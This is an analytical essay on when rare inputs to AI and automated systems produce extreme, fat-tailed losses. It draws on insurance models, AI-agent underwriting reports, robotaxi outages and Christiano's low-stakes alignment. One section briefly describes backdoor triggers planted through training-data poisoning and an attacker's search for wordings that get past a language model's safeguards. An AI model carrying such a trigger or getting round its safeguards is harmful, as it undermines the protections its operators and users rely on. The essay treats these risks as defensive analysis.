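Wildfires don't fit the derivation exactly. A fire that spreads at a steady speed in all directions burns an area proportional to the square of the time, which is slower than exponential growth. Random containment then gives a heavy tail that isn't a power law. The amount of forest available to burn also limits a fire's size. Newman plots all the wildfires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996, whose sizes span six orders of magnitude, and thinks they could follow a power law up to a point, beyond which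 very large fires become exponentially rarer.

### Capping, isolating and reversing losses

Because every real loss has a maximum, an infinite mean can only come from extending a fitted curve too far. *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* gives the example of earthquakes. If their power law continued to infinite sizes, they would release energy at an infinite average rate, which is impossible on a finite planet. Likewise, a reader of *What's hard about long tails* commented that a fire insurer can't pay for more buildings than it covers.

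But a finite mean may still be a very large one. Suppose that the damage from the worm stops growing when it reaches a cap, perhaps because no vulnerable machines are left. The expected loss per outbreak is then:

| Outbreaks stopped each day | α | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.5 | $62,000 | $2 million | infinite |
| 50% | 1 | $7,900 | $14,800 | infinite |
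| 75% | 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

When α is 2, the cap hardly affects the expected loss, since so few outbreaks reach it. When α is 0.5, raising the cap a thousandfold multiplies the expected loss by about 32, so estimating it requires knowing the cap fairly well. The cap doesn't change the chance of exceeding any amount below it.

A cap can limit one party's share of a loss or the damage itself. An insurance policy with a limit of $1 million caps what the insurer pays, but the policyholder or the victims bear the rest of the damage. Insurers also use sub-limits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss, and exclusions, which set the cap for a kind of loss at zero. A limit on permissions reduces the damage itself. If an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) can spend at most $500 from one account, its mistakes with that account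 can't cost more than $500, however strange the request that led to them. But this doesn't limit the total that a thousand such agents could spend, or the damage an agent could do with any confidential data it can read.

Isolation limits how far a harm can spread. If a company divides its network into compartments and a worm can't cross between them, it can damage only the compartment it enters. This caps the loss only if the barriers always hold. If one outbreak in a hundred gets through and then spreads as it would have without them, very large losses become a hundred times rarer, but the tail index stays the same.

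*Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, relies on a form of isolation to handle failures that nobody can rule out. A rare combination of inputs might make a system "go haywire", or a user might get past its safeguards and obtain information about biological weapons. Since no developer can show that every system in a large population will always behave safely, *Safety Cases* proposes designs in which many systems would have to misbehave before the outcome became unacceptable. This protection depends on the assumption that the systems won't all fail together.

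Reversal undoes some of the damage afterwards, for example by restoring deleted files from a backup. If it recovers 90 per cent of every loss, α is unchanged. With α = 1, a net loss above $1 million becomes ten times rarer. In the worm example, stopping three quarters of outbreaks each day instead of half made such a loss a thousand times rarer, because faster containment raises α. Reversal also tends to fail for the gravest harms, such as deaths or the publication of a secret.

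*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) includes some of these safeguards in a proposed method for insuring AI agents. The method records what data an agent can access, whether it can write, delete or execute files, its "blast radius" (how much its actions can affect), and how reversible those actions are. These features describe the damage an agent could do, even if it hasn't done any yet, which is useful when there are few past losses to learn from.

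### What is known about the severity of AI harms

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses VCDB, a public collection of cyber incidents, to test whether the paper's features cover the main ways an agent could cause a loss. Of 10,037 incidents, 10,036 fit at least one of the paper's categories. But the paper explicitly does not use these records to estimate how often AI agents would lead to claims. It treats how often losses occur, and how much they occur together, as assumptions that vary by scenario. It also keeps its monetary benchmarks for severity separate from the category count.

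Cyber losses may be a sensible starting point for estimating the tail of losses from agents that work on computer networks. But using the same tail index would assume that harms from agents spread and stop at about the same relative rates as harms from cyber incidents. For agents, g could be higher if they work faster than a human intruder, and c could be higher if an operator can switch off every copy at once.

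*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, provides more direct evidence. It includes an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, that draws on public incident databases, company disclosures, lawsuits and usage figures. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and that the indices combine very different things. The ratio also measures only the frequency of incidents, so it could fall even if the worst incidents became far more costly.

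Trout and colleagues describe severity through a series of cases instead of a distribution. In 2022, Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search feature, which the company blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits, each of which might settle for millions or tens of millions. Trout and colleagues conclude from these cases that the upper bound of losses per incident appears to be rising.

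The largest loss should rise somewhat even if the severity distribution stays the same, because more incidents mean more chances of a large one. Under a Pareto law, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α). If incidents doubled each year for three years and α were 1.16, the largest would grow about sixfold. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than that, so the number of incidents alone probably doesn't explain it. But these are a few cases that attracted attention, and some of the amounts are only claims or guesses at settlements. The cases suggest that AI systems now do work in which mistakes are more expensive, but a power law, a log-normal and an exponential with a larger mean could all produce a similar list.

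Trout and colleagues say only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. That would matter to insurers because more variable losses require larger capital reserves, even when the expected loss is the same. In the extreme case, selling more policies would add exposure to catastrophe faster than it added premiums.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. They illustrate both sizes of loss with events from outside AI. Their example below $50 billion is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples above it are the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion. These figures show how much a society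 can lose in one event, but not how likely an AI system is to cause a loss of that size.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their incident data and that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents. This could eventually provide enough recorded losses to study the tail. Even then, they expect models based on past losses to lag behind, because the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own is doubling about every four months.

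Two mathematical papers on catastrophic AI risk begin with a model of losses instead. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) adapt a model from insurance, particularly cyber-insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, each causes a loss Z, and the total loss is their sum. In the simplest version, Z has an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. Carpenter and colleagues choose this distribution for convenience and don't claim that AI losses follow it. They list four kinds of catastrophe (disruption of transport and other infrastructure, failures of energy systems, biological harm and military escalation) and describe the tail properties of each as unknown.

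Carpenter and colleagues' general version assumes less about Z, but it still requires a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which is a single function from which one can derive the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on. A Pareto law with α = 1.16 has an infinite mean square, so it has no such function. Taken literally, the assumption excludes every heavy-tailed distribution, including the log-normal. They also say that their framework can handle catastrophes with extreme losses, and they cite research on models of that kind, but those models would need a weaker assumption than the one they state. Their formula for the uncertainty of the average loss has a similar limit. It divides the variance by the number of events, so it gives no finite answer when α is 2 or less.

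Carpenter and colleagues would use judgment to fill the gap in the data. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, and experienced underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Their precedent is a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This could produce a severity distribution for AI, but its tail would depend on which scenarios people thought of and what costs they assigned to them.

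*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives a Pareto-like tail from a model in which an AI system is stable until some variable, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, crosses a threshold. The system then jumps to a different state and losses begin. Perrier considers two ways the loss could depend on d, the distance past the threshold, which lead to different tails.

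In one case, the loss grows with the distance d past the threshold. Perrier's main example has a state that grows as the square root of d, so if the loss is the square of that state, it is proportional to d and has the same kind of tail. The loss is exponential if d is, and follows a power law only if d does. In the other case, the loss is enormous just past the threshold, for example when it equals 1/d. A loss above y then requires d to be less than 1/y. For large y, the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/y, as long as the variable has a positive probability density just past the threshold. The loss therefore has a fat tail with α = 1, without assuming that the variable has one. Newman describes this mechanism for the inverses of random quantities.

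Which of the two, if either, applies to AI depends on how real systems fail. Perrier doesn't fit the model to any incidents, notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk", and leaves open what the variable would represent in practice.

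## Why rare inputs alone do not produce extreme losses

The inputs to a machine learning system often have a long tail, and such systems often fail at a higher rate on rare inputs, but these two facts don't imply that the losses they cause are fat-tailed.

To see why, take a single decision, meaning one output that a system gives to one input. Let L be the loss it causes, which is zero if nothing goes wrong. The chance that L exceeds an amount x is a sum over all categories of input:

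P(L > x) = Σ f(i) × q(i) × P(S(i) > x).

Here f(i) is the frequency of category i, q(i) is the failure rate in that category, and S(i) is the severity of a failure there. Statisticians call this a mixture because it weights each category's loss distribution by how often that category produces a failure. *Asymptotic tail behavior of phase-type scale mixture distributions* (Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie, 2015) studies mixtures of this form because insurance mathematicians use them to approximate heavy-tailed claims.

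The argument's conclusion is about what happens as x grows, but x appears only in the severity factor, and the premises are about f and q. Frequencies can therefore affect the tail only by changing the weight given to existing severities.

### When every failure has a maximum cost

Suppose that no failure in any category can cause a loss greater than M. When x is M or more, P(S(i) > x) is zero for every category, so every term in the sum is zero and no single loss exceeds M. The proof does not depend on frequencies or failure rates, so it holds for any number of categories and any exponent of the input distribution.

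As an example, take a customer service program that can answer a million kinds of question and can issue refunds of up to $100. The questions follow Zipf's law. The program gets 1 per cent of the 1,000 most common kinds wrong, 10 per cent of the next 99,000 and 50 per cent of the last 900,000, and every mistake costs the full $100. Over a million independent decisions, the results for three values of the Zipf exponent a are:

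| a | Decisions that fail | Expected total loss | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | $37.1 million | $48,000 |
| 1 | 11.7% | $11.7 million | $32,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | $1.3 million | $11,000 |

Lowering a from 1.5 to 0.5 makes the program about 29 times as expensive for the shop, and 92 per cent of the failures then come from the last 900,000 categories. But the largest single loss is $100 in every row.

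The total also stays close to its mean. With a = 1, it falls within about half a per cent of $11.7 million 95 per cent of the time. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, covers every input distribution at once. For n independent losses between zero and M, the chance that the total exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

e^(−2t²/(nM²)).

If a system makes a million independent decisions and each loses between $0 and $100, the chance that the total loss exceeds its expected value by $1 million or more is at most e^(−200), or less than 1 in 10^86.

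The result holds even without a strict maximum loss. Suppose losses in each category follow an exponential distribution with a mean of at most $100. Then P(S(i) > x) is at most e^(−x/100) for every category, and so is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The chance that a decision loses more than $2,000 is therefore at most 1 in 485 million. Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie give a general version for severities whose distributions have the same shape in every category but different scales. The shape can be any phase-type distribution, a thin-tailed family that includes the exponential. The mixture is heavy-tailed if and only if the scales have no upper bound, so even infinitely many rare categories produce thin-tailed losses when the scales are bounded.

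### Many small harms

Small losses can still add up to a very large one. A failure that happens once in a million uses will happen about a thousand times a day in a system used a billion times a day. That volume is realistic, since ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to a United Nations University page, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

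A thousand failures a day at $100 each cost $36.5 million a year. If the failures are independent, there will be between about 940 and 1,060 of them on 95 days out of 100, so the operator can budget for them. If each failure killed one person instead, 365,000 people would die in a year. The losses would be disastrous but still thin-tailed, with no single event killing more than one person.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring rare failures. They define "tail risk" as the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, however severe the harm. Their evidence comes from putting 313 harmful requests to five small language models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000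 answers per request, 74 per cent got at least one. Each request's wording stayed the same, so varied inputs did not cause the increase.

For large deployments, the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the "aggregate risk", is a poor guide to total harm. Over a billion queries, this chance is practically 100 per cent whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in ten thousand, but the expected number of failures is 1,000 at the lower rate and 100,000 at the higher rate.

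The totals stay steady only if the decisions go wrong independently. If a single fault made all million refund decisions go wrong together, the shop would lose $100 million at once. A limit on the loss from each decision doesn't prevent a much larger loss when one fault affects many decisions.

### A fat tail from one familiar input

The argument also fails in reverse, because losses can be fat-tailed when the inputs have no long tail at all. Imagine a mail filter that only ever receives one kind of phishing email, which it has seen countless times in training. It lets through one in 1,000. Each email that gets through starts an outbreak of a computer worm, and the damage follows a Pareto law with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of α = 1. The sum then has a single term:

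P(L > x) = 1/1,000 × 1,000/x = 1/x, for x in dollars, from $1,000 upwards.

One email in a million causes more than $1 million of damage, and one in a billion causes more than $1 billion. Over a million emails, the filter will let about 1,000 outbreaks through, and half of them will cost less than $2,000. But the worst one has an even chance of costing more than $1.4 million and a one-in-ten chance of costing more than $9.5 million.

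Collecting data on unusual emails wouldn't help the owner of this filter, because there are none and the missing mass is zero. A lower failure rate would help only in proportion. If the filter let through one email in 10,000, outbreaks of every size would become ten times rarer, but α would still be 1.

### When severity rises with rarity

Variety among inputs can still produce extreme losses, because a mixture of categories that each have thin-tailed losses can itself have a fat tail. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025), a paper on insurance models, explains that mixing almost always increases volatility, and that any sizeable weight at the upper end of the mixing distribution can greatly affect the tail. Rare inputs can supply that weight only if rarer categories also have larger losses.

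Suppose that the category at rank r has the frequency C × r^(−a), with a above 1 so that the frequencies of infinitely many categories can add up to one. Suppose also that a failure in that category costs

s(r) = m × r^b,

where m is the cost of a failure in the most common category and b sets how steeply severity rises as categories become rarer. To begin with, let the failure rate q be the same in every category.

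A failure costs more than x only if its category has a rank above

R = (x/m)^(1/b).

The chance that an input comes from beyond rank R is the sum of C × r^(−a) over all higher ranks. For large R, the sum is close to the integral of the same expression, which is C × R^(1−a)/(a − 1). Substituting for R gives

P(L > x) ≈ q × C/(a − 1) × (x/m)^(−(a−1)/b).

This is a power law, with tail index

α = (a − 1)/b.

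The tail of losses is fatter when a is closer to 1, because more of the inputs are rare, and when b is larger, because failures on rare inputs then cause larger losses. If b is zero, every failure causes a loss of m, so there is no tail. If b is negative, failures on common inputs cause the largest losses, and the maximum is again m.

With a = 2, the most common category accounts for 61 per cent of inputs. If m is $1, the chance that a given failure exceeds two levels of cost is:

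| b | α | Cost above $1,000 | Cost above $1 million | Expected cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 1.6 trillion | $1.59 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 1,600 | infinite |

Both rows have the same inputs and the same failure rate. With b = 0.5, a failure costs more than $1,000 only if its category ranks below the millionth place, but with b = 2, any category ranked 32nd or lower is enough. The expected cost of a failure is infinite in the second row because severity rises exactly as fast as frequency falls, so each of the infinitely many categories adds the same 61 cents.

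The number of real categories is finite, so the tail has a cutoff. With N categories, no failure costs more than m × N^b. If N is a million, this maximum is $1,000 when b = 0.5 and $1 trillion when b = 2. The expected cost per failure when b = 2 is now finite. It is about $608,000 with a million categories, even though 61 per cent of failures cost $1, and about $6,080 with 10,000 categories. Estimating it therefore requires knowing how many categories there are, which is hard to establish when most of them have never come up.

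If the number of categories is finite, a can also be 1 or less. When a = 1, the formula gives α = 0, which isn't a power law. The chance of a loss exceeding x then falls only with the logarithm of x until x reaches the cutoff. With a million categories, m = $1 and b = 2, about 24 per cent of failures would cost more than $1 billion. Few systems can have severities that rise so steeply, but when a is near 1, the size of the losses depends almost entirely on b and the number of categories.

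If the failure rate q rises with rarity, α stays the same, because q can't exceed one and must eventually level off. If the system instead hands unfamiliar requests to a person, so that q falls with rarity as r^(−d), the tail index becomes (a − 1 + d)/b. With a = 2, b = 2 and d = 1, α doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Failures within a category also need not cause equal losses. If the losses in each category are random, with a thin tail and a scale of s(r), Breiman's lemma implies that α stays the same and only a constant factor in the tail probability changes. Compared with a fixed loss of s(r), exponential losses with mean s(r) double the chance of a very large loss when α = 2 and reduce it by 11 per cent when α = 0.5. Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie work through the case b = 1, in which the frequency of category i falls as i^(−a) and its loss scale is i. They obtain a tail index of a − 1, which matches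 the formula.

Even here, a long tail of inputs isn't necessary. Suppose that each category is half as common as the one before and a failure in it causes twice the loss. The ten most common categories make up 99.9 per cent of inputs, so there is almost no long tail, yet the losses follow a power law with α = 1, as they did for the worm that doubled its damage every day. Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie show that if severity instead rises by a fixed amount from each category to the next while frequency halves, the losses are heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed. The chance of exceeding x then falls roughly as e^(−c√x) for some constant c. In all these cases, the tail of the losses depends on how fast severity rises compared with how fast frequency falls, and counting inputs measures only how fast frequency falls.

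### Must a long tail contain a catastrophe?

Adding categories makes a catastrophe more likely only if the added categories have some chance of allowing one. If each category independently has a one-in-a-million chance, a system with three million categories has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that allows a catastrophe. But the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption about severity. For the bird app Merlin, the chance per category is practically zero, and would stay so with eight million species instead of eight thousand.

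The objection is more plausible for a general-purpose AI agent that can run commands on a company's computers, because some commands could do enormous damage. But the evidence that a catastrophe is possible is the agent's access to the computers. An agent that handled only ten kinds of request might be just as dangerous if it had the same access.

In the million-category Zipf distribution with a = 1, a category among the last 900,000 accounts for an average of one input in 5.6 million. If one such category is catastrophic, a system with 1,000 inputs a day would encounter it about once in 15 years, while a system with a billion inputs a day would encounter it about 180 times a day. The developer of the larger system would probably learn of the problem within the first hour. A catastrophe that stays hidden at that scale must come from a much rarer category or also depend on something other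 than the input.

A single catastrophic category doesn't make the losses fat-tailed either. Suppose each failure in that category costs $1 billion and every other failure costs at most $100. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then the same for every x from $100 up to just below $1 billion, and zero from there on. The operator has good reason to worry about that category, perhaps more than anything else about the system. But a power law fitted to the losses would wrongly show the probability falling between $100 and $1 billion, and would predict losses above $1 billion, which can't happen.

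### Unseen categories and unknown severity

Unseen categories pose a harder problem, because nobody has observed what a failure in them would cost. If no failure in a known category can cost more than $100, the chance that a decision loses more than $100 is at most the missing mass, which is the probability that an input falls in an unseen category. This limits how often such losses occur, but not how large they are. For a developer whose missing mass is 15 per cent, even the limit on frequency is very weak.

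The economist Martin Weitzman developed a mathematical version of this worry in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed, but an analyst has to infer its standard deviation from past observations. The data will be compatible with many values, some of them large, so the analyst's forecast averages over all of them. That average is a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. With ten observations, a known mean and a standard prior that favours no particular scale, the forecast chance of a result more than ten sample standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 1.3 million. If the standard deviation were known, the chance would be about 1 in 10^23. More data make the forecast's tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite number of observations.

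In Weitzman's model, this uncertain quantity is the logarithm of future consumption, net of climate damage. The value of an extra unit of consumption therefore grows exponentially as outcomes get worse, while the probability of those outcomes falls only as a power. Without a limit on the damage, the expected value of that extra unit is infinite, a result he calls the "dismal theorem". This result depends on the logarithm. If the quantity with the t distribution were a loss in dollars instead, ten observations would give it a tail index of 10, and its mean and variance would be finite.

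Weitzman also explains when the theorem doesn't apply. He writes that the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is "strong a priori knowledge that restrains the extent of total damages", and gives the example of a risk that affects only a small part of someone's assets. He is scornful of limits that modellers add only to remove the infinity, because the answer then depends on an arbitrary number. That criticism would apply to a shop that assumed a $100 cap because no mistake so far had cost more, but it would be much weaker if the bank refused to pay any refund above $100.

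Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, go further and consider errors in the estimate of the error. They begin with a normal distribution and suppose that its standard deviation may be too high or too low by some percentage, that this percentage is itself uncertain, and so on. With 25 layers of doubt and an error of 10 per cent at each, the chance of exceeding ten standard deviations is about 3.6 × 10^18 times what it was under the normal distribution, which brings it to roughly 1 in 36,000. With errors of 1 per cent, it rises about 3,300-fold. (The captions of the paper's two tables give these error rates the wrong way round.)

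These increases are large, but Taleb and Cirillo use "fat-tailed" for any distribution with thicker tails than the normal, whether or not it follows a power law. After 25 layers, the largest possible standard deviation is 10.8 times the original. Far enough out, the tail falls as fast as that of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The tail approaches a power law only as the number of layers grows without limit, and even then the mean stays finite.

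They also describe the error rates as epistemic, meaning that the rates concern what someone knows. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012), an earlier version of the argument, contrasts this "entirely epistemic" derivation of power laws with older ones, in which a process such as cumulative advantage produces the large values. Doubt about a standard deviation changes only the forecast, and has no effect on the large losses caused by a worm that doubles every day.

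The shop's refund program shows why the difference matters. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that no mistake can cost more than $100. She thinks that if she is wrong, losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum of $10 and α = 1. Her forecast is therefore fat-tailed, with a 1-in-10-million chance that the next mistake costs more than $1 million. She could reasonably use this forecast to decide how much money the shop should keep in reserve.

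But the program's actual losses don't come from a 99-to-1 blend. Either the cap holds and no mistake loses more than $100, or it doesn't and about one mistake in ten does. Fifty mistakes in a row without such a loss would cut her doubt from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. By contrast, the frequencies in the mixture formula describe how often each category of input comes up, so if one input in a million belongs to a category with ruinous losses, that rate stays the same however many safe inputs she has seen.

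If the cap failed only under some rare combination of circumstances, she would learn much less from fifty mistakes, which is Weitzman's point about the limits of past data. She would then do better to check how the cap works, for instance whether the bank enforces it or only the program does, and whether the program can split one refund into several payments. Until she knows, she has good reason to test further, hold reserves or add a second limit. She can't conclude from her ignorance that the program's losses are fat-tailed, or from a clean record that they are capped. To show that they are fat-tailed, she would need evidence about the losses themselves, such as a way for one wrong refund to trigger others, or records in which the largest losses keep growing with no sign of levelling off.

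## Conditions under which rare inputs do lead to extreme losses

Rare inputs produce extreme losses only if some further fact, called a linking condition, also holds. There are at least five such conditions: failures on rarer inputs cause larger losses, one event makes many copies of a system fail together, an attacker searches for the rare input, a single decision carries great authority or cannot be undone, or the harm spreads after the failure. Several of these can also produce extreme losses from ordinary inputs, so finding one doesn't show that rarity caused the loss.

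### Failures that cost more on rarer inputs

As the rank–severity calculation showed, losses can follow a power law if failures keep getting more severe as categories become rarer. One reason this happens is that people build safeguards against mistakes they have already seen. A shop that has handled thousands of refund disputes will have a limit on refunds, but perhaps no safeguard against a request nobody foresaw, such as one to erase every customer's order history.

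Another reason is that emergencies are both unusual and dangerous, though many unusual things aren't dangerous. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman counts anything under-represented in a self-driving car's training data as an edge case. His examples include flooded roads, which can drown a passenger, and leaves on deciduous trees in winter, which are probably harmless.

A single dangerous category can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose a stalled car usually costs other drivers $50 in lost time, but one stall in 1,000 blocks an ambulance and costs $50,000. That one stall adds about as much to the expected loss as the other 999 together. But one such category doesn't make the losses fat-tailed.

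To check for this condition, a developer can sort past failures by how common their categories are and compare the average losses. If failures in rare categories cause no greater losses on average than the rest, that is some evidence against the condition. But rare categories provide few failures to compare. If one in 200 of these failures is severe, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 100 is. A limit that applies to every category, such as a bank's refusal to pay any refund above $100, is much better evidence against the condition.

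Self-driving cars usually stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do, as Koopman told Fortune (2025). This general safeguard turns many possible crashes into short delays, as long as only a few cars need help at once.

### Many copies failing at once

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 3,000 stalls on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average three stall each day, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, and more than 15 stall on the same day about once in 22,000 years. If all 3,000 instead stall together on one day in 1,000, nobody could tell the difference from a single vehicle's record, and the average is still three a day, but the standard deviation is 95.

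A real fleet would probably have both independent and common-cause stalls. If 99 per cent of stalls are independent and the whole fleet also stalls together once in 100,000 days (274 years), the standard deviation of daily stalls is 9.6. The common cause accounts for only 1 per cent of stalls but about 97 per cent of the variance. Yet an operator who kept records for ten years would log about 11,000 stalls and have a 96 per cent chance of never seeing the whole fleet stall together.

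A common cause can stop the whole fleet instead of one vehicle, which raises the largest possible loss. The losses in this example aren't fat-tailed, because every fleet-wide stall involves the same 3,000 vehicles. For a fat tail, the number of vehicles stopped by a common cause would have to vary widely, just as a power cut can affect a street, a district or a region. The harm per vehicle may also rise with the number stopped, since one stopped car is a nuisance but hundreds can block a city's ambulances.

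Many cars fail at the same time only if an unusual input reaches many of them at once or something they all depend on fails. Identical software isn't enough, because two identical cars will tend to make the same mistake on the same input, but if they encounter it in different months, the mistakes are separate events.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, too many cars asked for confirmation at once.

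Waymo disclosed at a hearing that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the outage (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). If each request took a minute, 70 workers could answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly any car would wait long. At 80, the queue would grow by ten a minute, and a car that joined after an hour would wait almost nine minutes. A modest rise in demand can therefore leave cars stopped for minutes when each would have been helped quickly on its own.

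Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of the kind the regulator counts, which last at least two minutes and require outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the others people had to retrieve it. Requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

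The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded at least 63 retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is evidently the number of stops, not cars. City staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile networks, and CBS News reported that cars lost contact with the company as a result. Waymo's filing instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

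The outage is good evidence that a common cause can stop many vehicles, but weaker evidence about the effects of rare inputs. Dark signals are unusual, but the cars handled thousands of them. The rare event was hundreds of cars encountering dark signals on the same evening, which a test of one car at one intersection wouldn't reveal. Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The delays to emergency vehicles were serious, but the recorded harm was far smaller than the extreme losses from a major flood or an epidemic.

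Robotaxi fleets have also stalled without a power cut. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). If so, the stall did not require an unusual input from the road. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Such an evening comes only once a year, on a date known in advance.

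An operator can look for common causes by comparing the variance of daily failures with their mean. The two are about equal when failures are independent, but the variance is about 3,000 times the mean in the fleet that always stalls together. Ten years without a mass failure are weak evidence that the fleet is safe from one, so the operator should also list everything the vehicles share, such as software updates, mobile networks and remote staff, and test what happens when each one fails. Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there request help less often. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes as well, before they experience one.

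### Someone who looks for the rare input

The natural frequency of an input measures exposure only if nobody is choosing the inputs. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data may be able to teach it to behave normally except when a certain phrase appears. The attacker can then enter that phrase at any time, even if other users would almost never type it by accident. For example, a particular random string of twelve letters would come up by accident about once in 260,000 years if users typed a billion such strings a day.

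An attacker who hasn't planted a trigger has to search for a weakness, and hints make the search much faster. Guessing a twelve-letter password blindly could take 95 quadrillion attempts. If the system reveals whether each letter is right, it takes at most 312, or 26 for each position. Searching for a way past a language model's safeguards is somewhere in between, because attackers may be able to infer from a partial refusal which wording came closest.

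A program can also search out rare inputs without anyone intending harm. Suppose a planning program compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated value, but its estimate is far too high for one plan in 10,000. A plan chosen at random would rarely have this error. A program that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly evaluate one that does, and will probably choose it, because the error makes the plan look better than the rest.

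In the mixture formula for losses, an attacker changes the frequencies but not the severities. Most attackers will favour the categories where a failure does the most damage, so a category that was once rare can come to account for most of the expected loss. A limit on each loss still holds, but the total can grow large if the attacker repeats the attack. An attacker who finds a wording that yields an undeserved $100 refund can use it 10,000 times and take $1 million.

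This condition is absent if outsiders can't influence the inputs, as with a sensor inside a sealed machine, or if they would gain nothing by doing so. Neither is true of a public chatbot. For such systems, *Safety Cases* suggests weaker evidence, such as moderation that stops users from refining an attack over many attempts and tests of whether attacks that work on openly available models also work on the system in question. It also suggests filtering the training data and maintaining strong internal security to guard against planted triggers.

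### Decisions that nobody can take back

A program with authority over a company's entire reserves can cause an extreme loss with its first mistake, even on a routine request. Rarity makes this worse because developers discover many faults by seeing them happen. If the first failure in a rare category empties the account, they discover the fault too late to prevent the loss.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it on the new cases before the losses become large, so rare inputs need no special preparation. In a high-stakes situation, one decision or a handful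 can do unacceptable damage before anyone retrains the system. Christiano calls this part of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he doesn't quite know how to define it.

His formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can cost compared with any alternative, if the system behaves as intended from then on. k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of a mistake, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

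ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. If ρ = $100, k = 1,000 and the constant is one, the average is at most $10 per decision over 100 million decisions and $1 over ten billion. If ρ is instead $1 billion, the bound over ten billion decisions is $10 million per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

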